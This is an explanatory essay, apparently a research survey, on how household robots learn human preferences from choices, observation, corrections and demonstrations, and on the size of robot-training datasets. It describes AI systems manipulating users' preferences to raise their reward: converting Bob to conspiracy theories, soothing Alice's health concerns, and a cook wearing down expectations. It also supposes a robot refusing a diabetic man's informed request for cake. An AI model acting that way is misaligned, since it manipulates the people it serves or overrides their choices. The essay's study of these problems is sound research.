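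*U*(quick) − *U*(thorough) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β ≈ 1.39 / β

The scores give the same number with a minus sign. After a hundred choices, the robot would be nearly certain that she prefers the quick option, and after a hundred scores, nearly certain that she prefers the thorough one. After an equal mix of the two, it would conclude that she doesn't care. The model treats inconsistent answers as random slips, which cancel out over many questions. But her inconsistency follows a pattern, so more answers make the robot more confident without making it more accurate. The robot would do better to record how it asked and what was going on at the time, and to treat each answer as evidence about what she wants in similar circumstances.

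Many preferences are much more stable than this. Someone who has drunk coffee without sugar for thirty years doesn't construct that preference when a robot offers to make a cup. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, a model built from users' feedback correctly predicted how they would rank nearly all of a set of controllers they had not tried during training. Li cites two decision-making experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) in which standard models of rational preference could describe the choices of about half the participants but not the rest. A robot can probably rely on answers about things people live with every day. It should be more careful with answers about the many unfamiliar trade-offs that a new household robot raises, such as how much privacy to give up for a cleaner bathroom.

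### Should a robot aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. They think a machine should still take account of what people want, but they argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, and that a machine that learns only the preference will misapply it. For example, two residents might each tell a robot to keep the old newspapers, one because she wants a relative's obituary and the other because he uses the paper to light the stove. Lists of the objects each had kept so far might be identical, but the first resident would be happy for the robot to recycle everything except the obituary page, and the second would be happy for it to burn that page.

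They also argue that some options have no ranking. Suppose a widower can't decide whether to keep his late wife's sewing room as it was or turn it into a bedroom for his grandchildren. If he thought the two equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as a better bed, would settle it. It doesn't, so he neither prefers one option nor considers them equal. A reward function gives each option a number, so it can't represent his position. If a robot presses him for an answer and he picks one to end the conversation, the robot will record a ranking he doesn't have.

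Promises are also hard to capture in a reward function that scores each moment separately. If a resident has told her sister that the newspaper will be there on Sunday, throwing it out on Friday breaks that promise, but nothing about the room on Friday shows this. The designer would have to include the promise in the robot's description of the situation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what they wanted in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It gives weight to their values, sometimes above an immediate request, and respects other people's interests. For the widower, the assistant would find out what each plan for the room involves, without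 recommending either.

A human cleaner already works this way to some extent. She doesn't read the letters, and she asks before throwing out anything that might matter, even if nobody has told her to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers could train machines on people's judgements of what good assistance looks like. They argue that much existing training already does this, though it isn't described that way, because the people who compare a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

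There are good reasons to aim at satisfying people's preferences. Li describes the traditional argument from economics and philosophy that people's well-being increases as they get what they prefer, so satisfying their preferences is a reasonable way to improve it. Critics reply that people can be misinformed, or can lower their hopes to fit poor circumstances. A defender can answer the first objection by saying that the target should be underlying preferences, which are informed by definition. The second is harder to answer, because people who have lowered their hopes may still be fully informed.

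Another defence is that somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and that person doesn't live in the house. A robot that follows sound standards of care might refuse a diabetic man a slice of his birthday cake, or keep suggesting that he eat something else, even if he knows the risk and still wants the cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include respect for autonomy among their standards, but they also let a person's values override their immediate request. They leave the details to society, and a manufacturer would have to decide when the robot should override a request.

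A household robot's role is also unclear. Li points out that in the same hospital, nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for the patient, while doctors focus more on diagnosis and treatment. A robot that tidies the coffee table and reminds the grandfather to take his tablets is partly a cleaner and partly a carer. As a cleaner, it would put his pill box away, but as a carer, it would leave the box where he can see it.

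In practice, the two sides agree about a lot of housework. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for a limited system doing a narrow task, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. In their view, a good assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, since no professional standard covers which mixing bowl the cook likes. Defenders of preferences can adopt many of the standards, because most people would, on reflection, want a cleaner who leaves their letters alone.

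They differ over cases like the widower's, where there may be no preference to find, and over requests that would harm somebody else. For a household robot, it is more workable to use standards of good service to set limits and guide hard choices, and to follow the person's preferences in everything else. This is still difficult when the robot itself has influenced those preferences.

### When the machine changes what people want

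Suppose a robot cook makes five dishes well, and its training rewards it for the ratings a family gives each meal. It could raise its ratings by learning to cook more dishes, or by serving the same five until the family stopped expecting anything else. Training can produce the second strategy without anyone programming it if it leads to higher ratings for less effort.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Standard methods assume one fixed reward function. Theirs allows the reward to depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and which the machine's actions can change. If the machine tries to please the person at every moment, it maximises the expected value of

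Σ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the machine's action, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that time.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though it only maximises his own ratings. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have a very similar objective.

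In another example, Alice asks her computer assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request it should follow. But if its training rewarded future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with behavior that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

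Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and found a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the machine has even more reason to win the person over |
| The person's at the start | The machine holds them to old views, or makes their later self miserable |
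| Whatever they would have thought at each moment without the machine | The machine can't help them reach better views, and may still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how their views develop | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| The person's at the next moment only | The machine ignores delayed harm and is less capable |
| A single judgement that the designer treats as correct | The designer has to pick it, and acting on it can still turn the person against it |
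| Every judgement the person could come to hold | Doing nothing may again be the only option left |

A machine that counts only the original preferences, as in the third row, can still serve a person badly, even though it seems to have no reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he isn't one yet and will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he gets.

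Planning over a shorter period isn't a reliable fix either. It would stop the system from converting Bob, because the conversion takes three steps to become worthwhile. But a system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, since it counts the click but not the loss of trust that follows.

The last row is the most cautious proposal. It accepts a policy π only if

*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(nothing) for every θ

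where *EU*_θ is the total reward that the person would expect in state of mind θ, and "nothing" means that the machine never acts. The machine may then change people, but only if every version of them would rate the result at least as highly as having no machine. This would allow a robot to teach a child to cook if the child would be glad of it both before and after. It wouldn't let a system convert Bob, because his original self objects. But it can also block worthwhile changes, since a person may object to something now and be grateful for it later.

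The mathematics can't determine which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers in Bob's case could describe a different situation, in which the influence seems desirable. A resident might object to having the magazines put away, then find after a month that she likes coming down to a clear table. Another might give up because the robot always takes them. Both have stopped leaving magazines out, and both may tell the robot they're content. Most people would say the robot had helped the first and worn down the second, but that judgement depends on why each of them changed.

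Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes that come from learning or reflection, which make the preference better informed, from those that come from drift or adapting to circumstances, which don't. This helps with the clear cases, but real changes are often a mixture. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer, but are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. Rising satisfaction scores over months of use are weak evidence that a robot is serving people better, because the scores would also rise if people had come to expect less.

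## What can a robot infer from watching people?

Residents show a lot about what they want through everyday actions. They drop the post in the same bowl, reach past three mugs for the fourth, and step around a half-built castle. A robot could learn from this without taking up any of their time. But it would have to assume something about how people's wishes lead to their actions, and its conclusions can depend more on that assumption than on what the residents did. This is true even when residents have settled wishes, and often they don't.

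### Working back from actions to wishes

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list reasons to do this instead of copying the person. The machine may have to do better than she does, work in new surroundings, or act for reasons that people can inspect. If a resident rearranges her kitchen, a robot that copied her movements will reach for a shelf that is no longer there, but one that learned she likes the plates near the cooker can find another place for them nearby.

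The calculation starts from a list of candidate reward functions. For each one, the robot works out *U*(*a*), the total reward that someone with that reward function could expect after taking action *a*. It then needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is noisy rationality, the exponential rule that several methods in earlier sections also used:

P(*a*) = exp(β *U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β *U*(*a*′))

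The sum runs over every action *a*′ she could have taken. As before, β measures how consistently she picks the better ones. The robot multiplies the probabilities of the actions it saw, and the product measures how well that candidate explains her behaviour. It can then keep the best candidate, or combine the products with its prior beliefs and keep a probability for each candidate.

Suppose a resident leaves a mug on her desk three nights in a row. The robot assumes she wants it either there or in the cupboard, and starts with even odds. The outcome she prefers is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and β = 2. If she wants the mug on the desk, she leaves it there with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88.1%. If she wants it in the cupboard, she leaves it on the desk with probability 11.9%. Each night therefore multiplies the odds that she wants it on the desk by e² ≈ 7.4, and after three nights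 they are about 403 to 1.

This calculation assumes that putting the mug away takes no effort. Suppose the effort subtracts 1.5 from the value of doing so, because the kitchen is downstairs and she is tired. Even if she wants the mug in the cupboard, taking it there is now worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and leaving it is worth 0, so she will usually leave it.

| Robot's model | Chance she leaves it, if she wants it on the desk | Chance she leaves it, if she wants it in the cupboard | Robot's belief after three nights that she wants it on the desk |
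|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores effort | 88.1% | 11.9% | 99.8% |
| Includes an effort of 1.5 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 71% |

On the fourth night she takes the mug downstairs. The robot that ignores effort counts this as cancelling one of the earlier nights, and is still 98% sure that she wants the mug on the desk. The other robot takes into account that someone who liked the mug on the desk would hardly ever carry it downstairs. Its odds shift by a factor of 40, and it is now 94% sure that she wants the mug put away. Watching for longer makes the disagreement worse. If she wants the mug in the cupboard, she will still leave it out on about 22 nights in 30, and the robot that ignores effort will become almost certain that she wants it on the desk.

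The second robot did better because someone told it how much the woman minds the stairs. If it has to infer that too, it can't tell from the mug alone what she wants. Leaving the mug out on 73% of nights fits a woman who wants it put away but finds the stairs a chore. It fits just as well with a woman who doesn't care where it goes and dislikes the stairs a little (an effort of 0.5), or one who mildly prefers it on the desk (a value of 0.5) and doesn't mind the stairs at all.

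Seeing her in different circumstances would help. When she is taking a plate down anyway, taking the mug too is almost no extra effort. The first woman would take it on 88% of such evenings, the second on 50% and the third on 27%. The robot could wait for evenings like that, or it could ask her.

### Wishes and mistakes

Waiting for the right evening works only if the robot knows how her wishes lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann examined what happens if it doesn't. They describe a person's behaviour as *p*(*R*), where *R* is her reward function and *p* is her planner, meaning everything that turns her wishes into actions, including habits, biases and mistakes. Even an observer that could already predict what she would do in every situation couldn't find *R*, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce exactly her behaviour.

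She may want the mug on the desk and be good at getting what she wants. She may want it in the cupboard and reliably do the opposite. Or she may want nothing and act purely from habit. The noisy-rational formula has the same ambiguity, since changing the sign of both β and *U* leaves every probability unchanged. Engineers set β above zero because they believe people tend to pursue what they want, which they could not have learned from any amount of observation.

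Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which takes hardly any more code than describing her behaviour. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are also about equally simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs.

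A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has to be longer than a bare description of it, because it must also include how strongly each bias affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They proved that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but argued only informally that every reasonable one is more complex.

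The suggested solution is to give the machine "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

No manufacturer would sell a robot that gave real weight to the possibility that residents want the opposite of everything they do, but milder versions of the problem come up in any house. Suppose the grandfather doesn't take his tablets three Tuesdays in a row, and Tuesday is when he plays cards. He may have skipped them because they make him drowsy, or forgotten them in the rush to get out. The robot should respect a decision to skip them, but remind him if he forgot. Watching more Tuesdays won't show which is happening, because he would leave the tablets untaken either way.

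### Do modest assumptions suffice?

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning can reply that they need only a roughly accurate model of how people choose, without ruling out every conceivable planner, and that psychology supplies much of that. Some have built specific weaknesses into the model, such as short-sightedness or false beliefs about how a machine will move, and inferred the weakness and the preference together. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hoped that a few minimal assumptions and enough data would suffice. The strength of this reply depends on what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

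In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that when a person has a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a joystick, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts but whose reward function the robot would get badly wrong. They constructed this person by changing her behaviour only at the actions the robot happened to observe, and they considered such a person unlikely to exist.

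They then added an assumption that rules her out. Roughly, raising the value of an option must never make someone less inclined to choose it. If a man already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't send him back to vanilla. The full condition is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least some amount *c*, as the reward parameters change. It gives

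E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) · E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* is the person's true reward parameters, θ̃ is the robot's estimate of them, π\* is how she really behaves and π̃ is how the robot thinks she behaves. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. As the model of her behaviour gets closer to the truth, the largest possible average error in the inferred reward shrinks in proportion.

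Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a robot's model of a person affect the reward it infers. In simulated grids, a traveller could stop at a nearby reward or risk a longer trip past lava to a better one. The traveller was either short-sighted or overconfident about where each step would lead. In a modified version of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, the robot had to work out where the pad was from how the player flew. In every case, a small error in the model of the traveller or player led to a small error in the inferred reward.

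In the test with real people, ten volunteers flew the lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the volunteers, then gave the robot models that mixed this network with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. The robot's estimate of where the pad was improved as the imitation network's share of the mixture increased.

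This only partly supports the reply. The test combined the volunteers' flights into a single imitation, so it doesn't show how individuals differ. The models improved by using a copy of the behaviour the robot was trying to interpret, which a developer with a new customer would not have. And the mathematics assumes that the data point to a single reward function, so it leaves out the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

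The mug is a useful check because it satisfies the chocolate-and-vanilla condition. Let θ be how much more the resident values the mug on the desk than in the cupboard, and suppose she wants it put away, with θ = −1. A robot that ignores the effort of putting it away, and sees her leave it on the desk on 73% of nights, will estimate θ = 0.5. That estimate is too high by 1.5, which is the effort the robot ignored. If the effort had been 0.1, the robot would have estimated −0.9 and put the mug in the cupboard, as she wanted. The error therefore grows in step with the flaw in the model, as one would expect from Hong and colleagues. But once the effort is greater than 1, the estimate becomes positive, and the robot leaves the mug on the desk every night even though she wants it put away.

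Modest assumptions are therefore enough when the factors they leave out matter less to the person than the preference the robot is trying to infer. A driver choosing between two lanes spends about the same effort on either, so a model that ignores effort may work well. Effort matters more in housework, because people buy household robots largely to do chores they want done but can't bring themselves to do. The effort of doing such chores outweighs the person's wish to have them done, almost by definition.

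### When the robot lacks the feature that matters

In the mug example, the robot already represented the mug's location as something that might matter. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, studied robots that can't represent what the person cares about. An engineer building an arm to hand over coffee will think of keeping the path short and the cup upright. The user may also care how close the cup comes to her face, or whether it passes over an expensive laptop, and what counts as "close" differs from person to person. Bobu argues that nobody could list every such feature in advance.

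Suppose a user pushes the robot's arm onto a longer path on exactly the mornings when her laptop is open on the desk, which is five out of ten. A robot that tracks path length but not laptops seems to see her choose the long path at random half the time, so it concludes that she doesn't mind which path it takes. It may then carry the coffee straight over the laptop.

One of Bobu's remedies is for the robot to estimate how well its features can explain the person's behaviour. If even the best explanation is poor, the robot is probably missing a feature and should be wary of learning from what it saw. In the laptop case, the push itself is a further clue, because someone who didn't mind which path the arm took would be unlikely to get up and push it. Bobu developed versions of this check for people who guide or correct an arm by hand and for people who control one remotely, and ran user studies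 of both.

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn what it is. In Bobu's approach, people teach the feature directly, separately from the task. In one method, the person provides "feature traces", short recordings that each concern a single feature. For distance from a laptop, a trace might begin with the cup directly over the keyboard and end with it at the far side of the table. In another method, the robot learns many features at once by asking people which of its movements seem similar. Both methods go beyond watching and take up the resident's time.

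The list of actions can also cause errors. Suppose an engineer enters three free spaces in the cupboard as three separate places for the mug. In the version that ignores effort, each night the mug stays on the desk then multiplies the odds by 16.5 instead of 7.4, because the resident seems to have turned down three alternatives instead of one, even though her behavior is the same. The problem is much larger for a robot arm that can reach a cup along thousands of nearly identical paths. Bobu proposed a different model of human choice, called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), to reduce this distortion.

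### Learning how someone likes their chores done

Chores make both problems worse, because a home contains an open-ended collection of objects and people have particular feelings about some of them. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, gives the example of expensive crystal glasses that were a wedding present. Researchers often learn preferences by describing made-up situations to people and asking which outcome they would like. Newman objects that this burdens people and that their answers may not match what they want while doing the task. His doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University studied what a robot could learn from people's behaviour during the task.

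Newman began with a simple task related to assisted eating, in which people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of three targets. Sensors recorded their eye movements, posture and muscle activity. He trained networks to recognise what a person was doing, such as looking around before moving or glancing back and forth to correct the arm's course. The networks did better with both eye and joystick data than with either alone. But their accuracy varied widely among people whose data he had left out of training. He concluded that a general model of people would need adjusting to each individual.

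In the next study, Newman's system, DegustaBot, gave a general-purpose vision-language model pictures of tables that one person had laid and the order in which they had put the objects down. The model then predicted how the same person would lay another table. Newman compared this prediction with an arrangement he had held back, measuring the root-mean-square distance between where the model put each object and where the person had put it.

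Newman showed people altered tables and asked whether they were acceptable, to find out how small that distance had to be. People objected strongly to random displacements but much less to structured ones. When the distance was below 0.01 on his scale, between 71.4% and 99.2% of them accepted the table. Very few predictions could be that close. Even the comparison he treated as an upper limit got below 0.01 in only 12.3% of cases, though it got below 0.05 in 78.7%. The best method without privileged information about where things were did about as well as his human baseline. More examples from the same person helped, perhaps with diminishing returns.

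Newman also found early signs that people laying a table may not be aiming for particular distances and positions. A table with everything shifted slightly to the left would score badly by that measure, but might still suit its owner if the forks were beside the plates. The results show that a few past examples carry information about a person's taste, but not how much of that taste the measure captured.

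In Newman's last study, a robot learned from corrections in a simulation. A person hands the robot objects to put away and moves any it misplaces to the right spot. If the person moves a blue bowl to the bottom shelf, the robot can put the next blue object there without being told. Newman first trained a large network on many simulated users so that the robot would start with sensible guesses about a stranger. He then added a simple linear model as the final stage, which could update after every correction.

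The combination started out about as accurate as the large network alone and adapted about as fast as a linear model alone. When the simulated users suddenly changed their preferences, the combination recovered best at first, but in the largest test the network alone later overtook it. These users were programs with consistent rules, so the study shows that the method can learn such rules quickly, but it doesn't show that real residents follow them.

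Newman's simulations also compared robots that learn about objects by their qualities, such as colour and material, with robots that learn about each item separately. Learning by qualities carried over to objects the robot had never seen, as long as the preferences depended on those qualities. When they didn't, learning about each item separately worked better. For example, a robot that has learned that glasses go in the dishwasher will handle a new tumbler correctly, but it may put the crystal glasses in too and ruin them.

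Some preferences carry over from one activity to another, and a robot that recognises them could need much less observation. Woodworth (2020), in *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, tested this with a robot that led people through exercises to prevent repetitive strain injury. The method used their choices of exercise to separate lasting preferences from those tied to a particular activity, and its predictions improved as it observed more sessions. The setting was narrower than a home because users picked exercises from a menu, so the robot already knew the options.

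### When the person knows the robot is learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that going about a task as usual while a robot watches is often a poor way to teach the robot. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show it where the spare beans are, or what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would slow down and show it these things, and the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

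"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models learning what a person wants as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only she knows what that is. The robot therefore gains by learning her preferences, and she gains by revealing them, without a separate reward for teaching. A robot that simply adopted the reward function it inferred from watching someone drink coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the shared reward leads the robot to get coffee for the person instead.

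In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. The robot learns only that she values paperclips more than staples. If it started out thinking every split of value was equally likely, it will estimate a paperclip's value at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she is better off overall.

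Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy needs to depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about the person's preferences. This makes the problem far easier than most games with hidden information, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that exact solutions are still difficult to obtain in practice. It treats the model as a theoretical tool and a starting point for practical methods.

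To teach a robot well, a person also has to know what it already believes, and some versions of the game assume that the person can read this directly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their simulated human infers what the robot probably believes from its actions, by keeping 100 guesses and discarding those that fit the actions badly. In one test, the human chose ingredients for a dish, and the robot tried to infer which dish and help. In the larger versions of this test, their method earned more reward than the three alternatives they tried.

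Li and colleagues also varied β, the consistency of the human's choices. At β = 0.5, human and robot never came to understand each other. At β = 1, the human's picture of the robot's beliefs became accurate after about 260 steps, and at β = 10 after about 80. But the robot became more certain of the human's true preference at β = 5 than at β = 10, which they attribute to highly rational humans taking fewer instructive actions. All the humans in these experiments were simulated using the noisy-rational formula, and the robot used the same formula to interpret their choices. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a real person doesn't follow it.

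*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines that risk. It compares a literal robot, which assumes that a person is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that the person is trying to teach it. Suppose a robot knows it may use the pavement and must work out whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both people keep to the pavement.

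A robot that starts from even odds that grass is allowed sees a woman walk on the pavement instead. A literal robot, which assumes she is just going for a walk, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching it, lowers the probability to zero because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If she was only walking to the shops, the pedagogic robot has ruled out the grass even though it may be allowed. A literal robot that mistakes a lesson for an ordinary walk is less certain than it could have been, but it can still learn more later.

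Milli and Dragan proved that the asymmetry holds in any game where human and robot share the same payoff. If U is the payoff for a given pair, then

U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, pedagogic robot)

A pedagogic robot, which treats actions as lessons, is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with a literal robot, which treats actions as ordinary. A teacher paired with a literal robot does at least as well as a non-teacher paired with one, since otherwise her teaching would not be effective. A non-teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for a non-teacher. Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson is therefore never better than mistaking a lesson for an ordinary action.

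They then used data from 60 people recruited online, who crossed a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, each of which was either safe or deducted 2 points, and the robot had to use each person's route to work out which colours were safe. In one condition, the researchers asked people only to score well. In the other, they told people that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. These people often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to draw attention to them.

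According to the proof, the pedagogic robot should do best with people who are teaching. But Critch and Krueger noted that when real people were teaching, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the would-be teachers varied, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. A drop of that size would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

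A more accurate model of the teachers didn't fix it. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small numerical example, adapted here to mugs. Suppose a robot makes three observations of people who want their mugs put away, two of them using the cupboard and one leaving the mug by the sink. It makes six of people who want their mugs on the desk, four of them leaving the mug there and two leaving it by the sink. In an accurate model, each group uses the sink a third of the time, so if the robot starts with even odds on the two groups, a mug by the sink doesn't help it tell them apart. A model in which the desk group uses the sink two thirds of the time predicts behavior less accurately, but it leads the robot to infer that a mug by the sink belongs to someone in the desk group, which is right in two cases out of three. The model's error happens to make up for the even starting odds, which ignore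 the desk group's larger size. Hong and colleagues' guarantee limits how large the error in the inferred reward can be, but it doesn't imply that every improvement in prediction will reduce that error.

Milli and Dragan suggest working on robots that are easier to teach, rather than robots that read more into what people do. The case for this is stronger in a home than in their grid experiment, where people in half the conditions were told that somebody was learning from them. Most of what a resident does in a day isn't meant as a lesson. If she walks around the rug with a tray of glasses, she may just be taking the shorter way to the table, but a robot that took this as a message to keep off the rug would stop vacuuming it.

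## What does it cost to teach a robot by demonstration?

A resident who walks round a rug with a tray may mean nothing by the detour. A demonstration is less ambiguous because the person is doing the task to show the robot how, so the robot can begin by copying. Demonstrating takes the person's time, and often the robot's too. How much time it takes, and how much of the person's skill it captures, depends on the recording method.

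### Recording a chore

The most direct method is for a person to guide the robot's arm through the task by hand while sensors record the positions of its joints. The arm can certainly repeat these movements, since it has already made them, and the teacher can feel when the arm touches a cupboard door. But her hands and body get in the way of the cameras, so the pictures differ from what the robot will see when it works alone. Guiding two arms at once, say to fold a towel, is also awkward.

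In teleoperation, the teacher controls the robot from outside the cameras' view. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) used this method to build *DROID*, a public collection of robot recordings. Their operators held the controllers of a virtual-reality headset, and the robot's gripper followed their hands. The system recorded the arm's movements 15 times a second, along with images from three stereo cameras, one on the robot's wrist. Controllers like these don't let the operator feel how hard the gripper is squeezing a cup.

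Another kind of teleoperation uses a matching pair of arms. The operator moves one arm, and the robot's arm copies it joint by joint. With two such pairs, one person can do two-handed work, although cheap versions give the operator little sense of touch. The equipment no longer has to be expensive. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a two-arm data-collection rig that costs under $6,000 and uses parts anyone can buy.

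People can record demonstrations without a robot by using gloves or handheld grippers. Sensors in a glove track the fingers and sometimes the pressure on them, while a handheld gripper carries a camera and moves much as a robot's gripper would. Sunday, a company developing a home robot, has its recording gloves in more than 500 households, according to Sacra's research note for investors, *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. *RDT2*, a paper on a general-purpose robot model, reports collecting over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a handheld device. But a person's arm bends and reaches differently from a robot's, so some recorded movements may not suit the robot. Khazatsky and colleagues write that handheld tools also limit the recording to a view from the wrist.

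The cheapest method is to film people doing chores, usually with a camera worn on the head. The video shows roughly what the worker sees, but software has to estimate how her hands moved, and the video doesn't show how hard she pressed. Jacobs reports in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* that the staffing company Instawork pays about $80 for roughly two hours of usable video.

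| Method | What it records | What it loses | Cost of a usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm by hand | Joint positions, camera images | A clear view of the scene | About $60, plus the robot |
| Headset and controllers | Joint positions, commands, camera images | The operator's sense of touch | About $60, plus the robot and headset |
| Matching arms | Joint positions, commands, camera images | Most of the sense of touch | About $60, plus the arms |
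| Glove or handheld gripper | Hand or gripper movements, close-up images, sometimes pressure | How the robot's own arm would have to move | The worker's pay, plus the device |
| First-person video | Roughly what the worker sees | Forces, exact hand positions, anything out of shot | About $40 |

The $60 is an estimate for an operator who earns $30 an hour and spends about half the time on failed attempts and resetting the room.

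### How large the collections have become

DROID was big for its time. Over 12 months, 50 people used 18 robots in 52 buildings to record 76,000 successful attempts of about 17 seconds each. That comes to 350 hours, or only seven per person. Many of them presumably had other work, but they also spent a good part of each session moving the robot, placing and calibrating the cameras, and listing possible tasks.

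A year later, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) trained a household robot using about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources such as different kinds of robot, laboratory recordings, and captioned pictures from the web.

By 2026, the largest collections were videos of people. Scale AI, which supplies training data, claims to have gathered at least 100,000 hours of footage for robotics. In August, Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, launched a phone app called Index that pays people to film themselves doing chores or their jobs. *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), from the Chinese robotics outlet 智东西, reports that Figure had tried buying recordings, but suppliers couldn't provide enough of sufficient variety and quality. At launch, Index held over 16 million clips from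 108 countries. In September, Леви reported in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that Index had more than 86,000 active contributors a week and received about 35 minutes of new video every second. At that rate, it takes in 50,400 hours a day, or 144 times as much as all of DROID.

An hour of DROID is more useful for training a robot than an hour of Index, because it includes the commands that moved the robot. Figure also doesn't use everything people upload. According to unwire.hk's *Figure AI 拍片做家務有錢賺 上載生活動作即可賺報酬 助人形機械人學識摺衫* (2026), software filters out poor footage, people check for fakes, and the system then removes duplicates, rebalances the tasks against quotas and writes captions. Each 1,000 hours of Index covers 373 tasks and 116 environments, or about nine hours per environment, compared with about seven hours per building in DROID. If the two counts are comparable,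 Index is far larger than DROID but has no more variety of locations per hour.

The price of an hour of video in Index is unclear. Figure had paid contributors $15 million by the launch, when it was receiving about 30 minutes of video a second, or 43,200 hours a day. At Instawork's $40 an hour, $15 million would buy less than nine days of video at that volume. So either uploads had been much slower for most of the app's four months of testing, or Figure pays much less than $40 per uploaded hour.

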